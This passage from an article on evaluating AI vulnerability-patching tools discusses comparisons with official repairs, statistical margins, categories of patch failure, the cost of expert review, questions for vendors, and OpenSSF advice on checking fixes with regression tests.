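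A human baseline would show whether developers do any better on the same flaws with the same time and information. The P2Patch study offers a partial substitute because it also tested the official repairs, using 390 attacks written for the study. The official repairs blocked 324 of them (83%). P2Patch, running on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, blocked about 300 (77%), and a single attempt by the same model blocked about 257 (66%). The official repairs left at least one attack open for 40 of the 101 flaws, and developers later closed 14 of the 66 gaps. These results show that an official repair is an imperfect standard, but the comparison isn't controlled, since the attacks are not a random sample and the maintainers may have had more time.

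Repeated runs show whether a tool succeeds reliably or only sometimes, but they don't make up for testing on a small number of flaws, as the 1Password study showed. Even with 112 bugs, Opus 4.7's result of 60.7% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. Results for each type of flaw matter too, because a tool that handles predictable random numbers well may fail at command injection.

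Finally, one success rate can't show what went wrong. The results for real flaws should separate:

- flaws that the tool missed or tried to repair but left open
- repairs that closed the flaw but broke a feature
- patches that added a new flaw, whether or not they fixed the old one
- runs that were inconclusive or failed for technical reasons

For harmless code, the test should count needless edits and how many of them broke something. A patch that leaves the original flaw open and adds another should count in both categories.

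### What a fair test costs

A test needs about 100 flaws of one type to measure a tool's success rate on that type to within ten percentage points. Testing ten types, with five runs per flaw, would produce about 5,000 patches. Generating the patches and running automated checks on them would cost about $10,500 to $14,000, based on the $2.11 to $2.81 per attempt in the 1Password study.

Expert review would take far longer. Two experts spending half an hour each on every patch would need 5,000 hours in total, or about two and a half years of full-time work for one person. Team Atlanta reviewed 630 patches by hand and, because of the work involved, ran each combination of agent and model only once. Wang and colleagues, who built Kumushi, consider expert review usually reliable but too slow for large backlogs.

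To save expert time, testers can run the automated checks on every patch and have experts review a random sample of those that pass. Reviewing 200 patches would take 200 hours at the same pace and would estimate the share of wrong patches to within about seven percentage points. Experts could also review a smaller sample of the patches that fail, to find good ones that the tests rejected.

A company that can't afford this could test a tool on flaws it has already repaired in its own private code, using the tests its developers wrote at the time. The models probably haven't seen that code, and the results would apply to the kind of software the company writes. The company would first have to remove the later version history.

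Buyers can also ask vendors how they measured their success rates. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, suggests asking:

- whether the test included the maintainers' own tests or checked only that the crash stopped
- whether the agent had internet access or the project's version history
- what the agent's instructions said about building and testing the code
- how the test counted timeouts and technical errors

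### OpenSSF's advice on checking a fix

OpenSSF's 2026 guidance is mainly for developers checking a particular fix, not for buyers comparing tools. It warns against trusting AI patches blindly and recommends requiring automated tests and human review before a merge. It also advises developers to turn every repaired vulnerability into a lasting check, such as a regression test, a static analysis rule or a fuzzing setup. In the same guide, Wheeler notes that AI can be especially good at fixes confined to a few neighbouring lines.

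The advice to write new tests has the best support in the results above, because many patches that passed the existing tests failed the developers' new ones. A regression test that only repeats the original PoC would add little, so developers also need to test other routes to the flaw and valid inputs close to it, such as `range(9.9, '0')`.

Who writes the test matters as well. OpenAI's instructions for Codex Security tell the agent to make the smallest safe change, add a regression test and confirm that the problem no longer occurs. This is better than rerunning a scanner, but the same agent writes both the patch and the test, so if it has misunderstood the flaw, both may contain the same mistake. For a serious flaw, a developer could write the test before seeing the patch.
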